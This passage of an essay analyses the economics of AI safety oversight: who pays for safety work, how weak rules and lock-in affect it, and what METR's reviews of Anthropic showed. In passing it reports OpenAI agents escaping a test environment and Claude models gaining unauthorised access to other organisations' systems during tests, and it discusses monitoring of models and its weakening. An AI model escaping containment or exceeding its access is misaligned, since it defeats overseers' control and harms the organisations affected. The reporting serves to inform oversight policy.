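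If the developer charges by the token, it may not do the training. A higher token price raises a deployer's cost per unit, and if its rivals' fees stay the same, the deployer loses 1.5 times what the developer receives. Each deployer still gives up half of its saving, or $30,000, so the developer receives only $20,000 from each. The total of $60,000 is $20,000 less than the training costs. The deployers could easily cover the shortfall together, but each negotiates separately and would rather let the others pay. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and finds that developers invest more in safety under fixed fees. Deployers usually pay by the token, so this result may matter in practice.

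The developer does have the advantage of spreading its safety work over all its customers. If it has enough customers, it may do so much that the deployers do none. In Tsoy's model, deployers do less safety work when the developer does more, but the total amount never falls. When deployers do none, the developer can spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit.

Minimum safety standards don't reduce the total either, although very strict ones could make the developer leave the market or deployers give up on AI. Dividing existing liability between the developer and the deployers changes only the fees, in line with the Coase argument described earlier.

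The results apply to everyday errors, such as bad advice or offensive answers. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, for which a developer can't rely on a smooth relationship between training examples and accidents. Tsoy also assumes that deployers are alike, that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

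*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a rule that applies only to deployers can make the finished product less safe, which conflicts with Tsoy's reassuring result about minimum standards.

In the paper's model, a developer and a deployer first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then does some safety work, the deployer adds more, and a safer product earns more revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the amount of safety work it does, so doing twice as much costs four times as much. The table uses the paper's formulas for an equal revenue split, in arbitrary units.

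| | Developer's safety work | Deployer's safety work | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The companies already reach 0.50 without a standard, but a standard of 0.49 would make the product less safe because it allows the developer to stop doing safety work. If the developer stopped without the standard, the deployer would still add only 0.25, and the developer would lose revenue. With the standard, the deployer has to do all the work, and it stays in business because it still makes a tiny profit. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter.

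In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect their ingredients but requires nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers may become careless because they know the restaurants will check everything.

Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. In the table's last row, the product is twice as safe and both companies earn more. An informal promise couldn't achieve this, because once the developer had done its part, the deployer would earn more by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues call the rule a *commitment device* because it lets each company rely on the other.

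Two differences in assumptions explain why a weak rule backfires here but not in Tsoy's model. Tsoy's deployers aim for a certain level of safety and make up for whatever the developer leaves undone, with or without a rule. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done, so a rule that makes it fill the gap lets the developer do less. The second difference is when the parties negotiate. Tsoy's developer would have to accept a lower fee if it left more work to deployers, while the developer in Laufer and colleagues' model keeps the share of revenue it agreed beforehand.

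Real markets probably have some of both. A large customer that tests a model before negotiating can demand a lower price if the model needs a lot of extra safety work. But deployers can't always do that work because, as Laufer points out, they may not easily find weaknesses in a model that somebody else built. A standard for deployers alone is riskier in those cases. If that standard is set above what the companies already achieve, though, it raises safety instead of backfiring, as long as the deployer can stay in business.

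### Deployers that can't easily leave

A deployer that builds its software around one developer's model may find it expensive to switch. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how this affects oversight by both companies.

The developer first decides how much evidence about its system to make available and how much to do to reduce harm. The deployer then decides whether to adopt the system and how closely to monitor it. Monitoring can produce evidence of harm. A regulator needs this evidence before it can fine the developer, and the deployer can use it to demand compensation. If the deployer can't credibly threaten to leave, the evidence is less useful to it, so it monitors less. The developer then faces a smaller risk of a fine and does less to prevent harm.

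The paper's example starts with a 60% chance of harm if the developer does nothing.

| | Deployer's monitoring | Developer's work to reduce harm | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is expensive | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is cheaper | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is cheaper and there are independent audits | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

In all three cases, the developer provides just enough documentation to satisfy its customers' purchasing rules. A buyer who read only the documents couldn't tell the 37% system from the 0% one. Burnat and Davidson call it *proxy compliance* when a developer meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

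Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the audits. With these numbers, audits a little over 40% as strong would eliminate the harm even if switching remained expensive. But the figures are illustrative. Burnat and Davidson also warn that an audit may itself become a formality if the auditor lacks independence or access. Their model has only one developer and leaves out the reputation that developer might build over time.

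Lock-in will matter more for some customers than for others. Many software firms on OpenRouter switch models within weeks, so they can threaten to leave. A hospital that has trained staff and adapted its records system to one model would probably take much longer to switch.

### When buyers can't see the quality of oversight

Even customers who want good oversight can't reward it if they can't tell which developers provide it. Suppose deployers value a good monitor at 40 cents per unit and it costs a developer 30 cents. If deployers could see which developers had one, those developers could charge enough to cover the cost. If they can't, and they believe half of all developers have one, they will pay only 20 cents extra to any developer. A developer with the monitor then loses 10 cents per unit, while one without it keeps the full 20 cents. Developers stop using good monitors, and deployers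 eventually stop paying extra. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for second-hand cars.

AI companies publish information about their safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, but the public version omits some material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a fuller internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, not because its safeguards were strong. Examples missing from the public version lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. A customer with only the public report might therefore have rated the monitoring too highly.

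Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers saw only the company's written report. Since then, Anthropic has given six METR staff company computers, office space, and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

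Greater access let METR judge more for itself, but it couldn't share all the evidence it saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Competition may therefore give companies a reason both to oversee their models well and to withhold the evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where missing evidence mattered.

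Those conclusions can differ from the company's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a judgement few customers could have made themselves.

Amodei has compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, has social ties to AI companies and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. The objection about authority is strongest, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor at will. The social ties are a reasonable concern, but METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is some evidence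 that they haven't silenced it.

These reviews concern extreme risks, mostly from Anthropic's own use of its models. They contain little about the filters that a tutoring company relies on. Deployers can test those filters to some extent, but users complain mostly about refusals, so pressure from customers is likely to reduce false refusals more than missed harms.

### Companies that accepted the cost

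OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is evidence that companies will sometimes accept a cost their rivals avoid. The Next Web reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI took on the cost of the pause and of its new monitoring while it was losing money and preparing to sell shares to the public.

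The breach of Hugging Face had already embarrassed OpenAI, so the pause may partly show that companies act once a failure becomes public. But OpenAI was also responding to internal tests of its unreleased Astra model, which outsiders couldn't have seen. That response is better evidence that it cared about the danger itself, or at least about the damage another incident would do to the company. It announced a second pause in September after its agents escaped from a test environment again, according to a Fortune headline.

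OpenAI continued with smaller training jobs, and Altman still expected new models soon, so nobody outside the company can tell how much business it lost because of the pause. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine. He said how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended.

Reputation can also encourage a company to look for its own failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, it discovered that it had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained the fourth case. Preparing for an outside review therefore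 improved the company's own oversight before the reviewers had read anything.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other cases of similar severity. If each review by Claude had cost 10 cents, reviewing the flagged transcripts would have cost $920,000, compared with $48.1 million for all of them.

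Lower costs like these can make up for a weak incentive. The firm that bore a quarter of the loss would resume reviewing every output if a review cost less than $2. It would also have a reason to spend $5 to review each flagged output, because each review prevents an average loss of $56, of which the firm would bear $14. A developer whose monitoring overhead falls from about 24% to 1% has much less to gain by switching the monitor off. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so a cheap monitor may catch less in future.

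### Open-weight models

Developers also compete with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without the original developer's checks. Fast Company Middle East gives the example of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model in July when safety checks blocked its investigation of the break-in.

Competition from open models limits how much of an oversight cost a developer can pass on. Suppose a deployer pays a developer 50 cents per task. An open model would cost 5 cents, but its weaker answers would cost the deployer another 50 cents in corrections and lost business, for a total of 55 cents. The developer can raise its price by up to 5 cents before the deployer has a reason to leave. If a new monitor costs 8 cents per task, the developer has to absorb at least 3 cents of it. If the monitor also blocks harmless requests, costing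 the deployer 2 cents per task, the developer can raise its price by only 3 cents and has to absorb at least 5 cents.

A developer that earns less on each sale doesn't necessarily do less safety work. Tsoy finds that open models and rival developers reduce the fees a developer can charge without changing how much it gains from an additional improvement in safety. It therefore invests the same amount in safety as long as it can stay in business. If deployers switch to an open model, the total amount of safety work generally falls, because each deployer has to do its own and no developer spreads the cost across them.

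A deployer that switches can still add its own checks, and hosted safety models are cheap, but a rule that applies only to developers selling access to their models can't require it to. Those developers would also lose more under such a rule than under one that covered every firm. In the three-firm example, each firm loses $4.94 when all three have to run the check. When one is exempt, the other two lose $9.75 each and the exempt firm gains $10.25.

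The customers most likely to leave are those who lose least by using a weaker model and those most bothered by the checks. Some will be honest biologists or security researchers tired of refusals, and others will be people the checks were meant to stop. Stricter oversight by the developer may therefore protect third parties less than it appears to, because some of the riskiest use has moved to a model without the developer's checks. How much the developer can raise prices also depends on how far ahead its model is. If a better open model reduced the cost of weaker answers from 50 cents to 46, the developer in the example could pass on only 1 cent per task.
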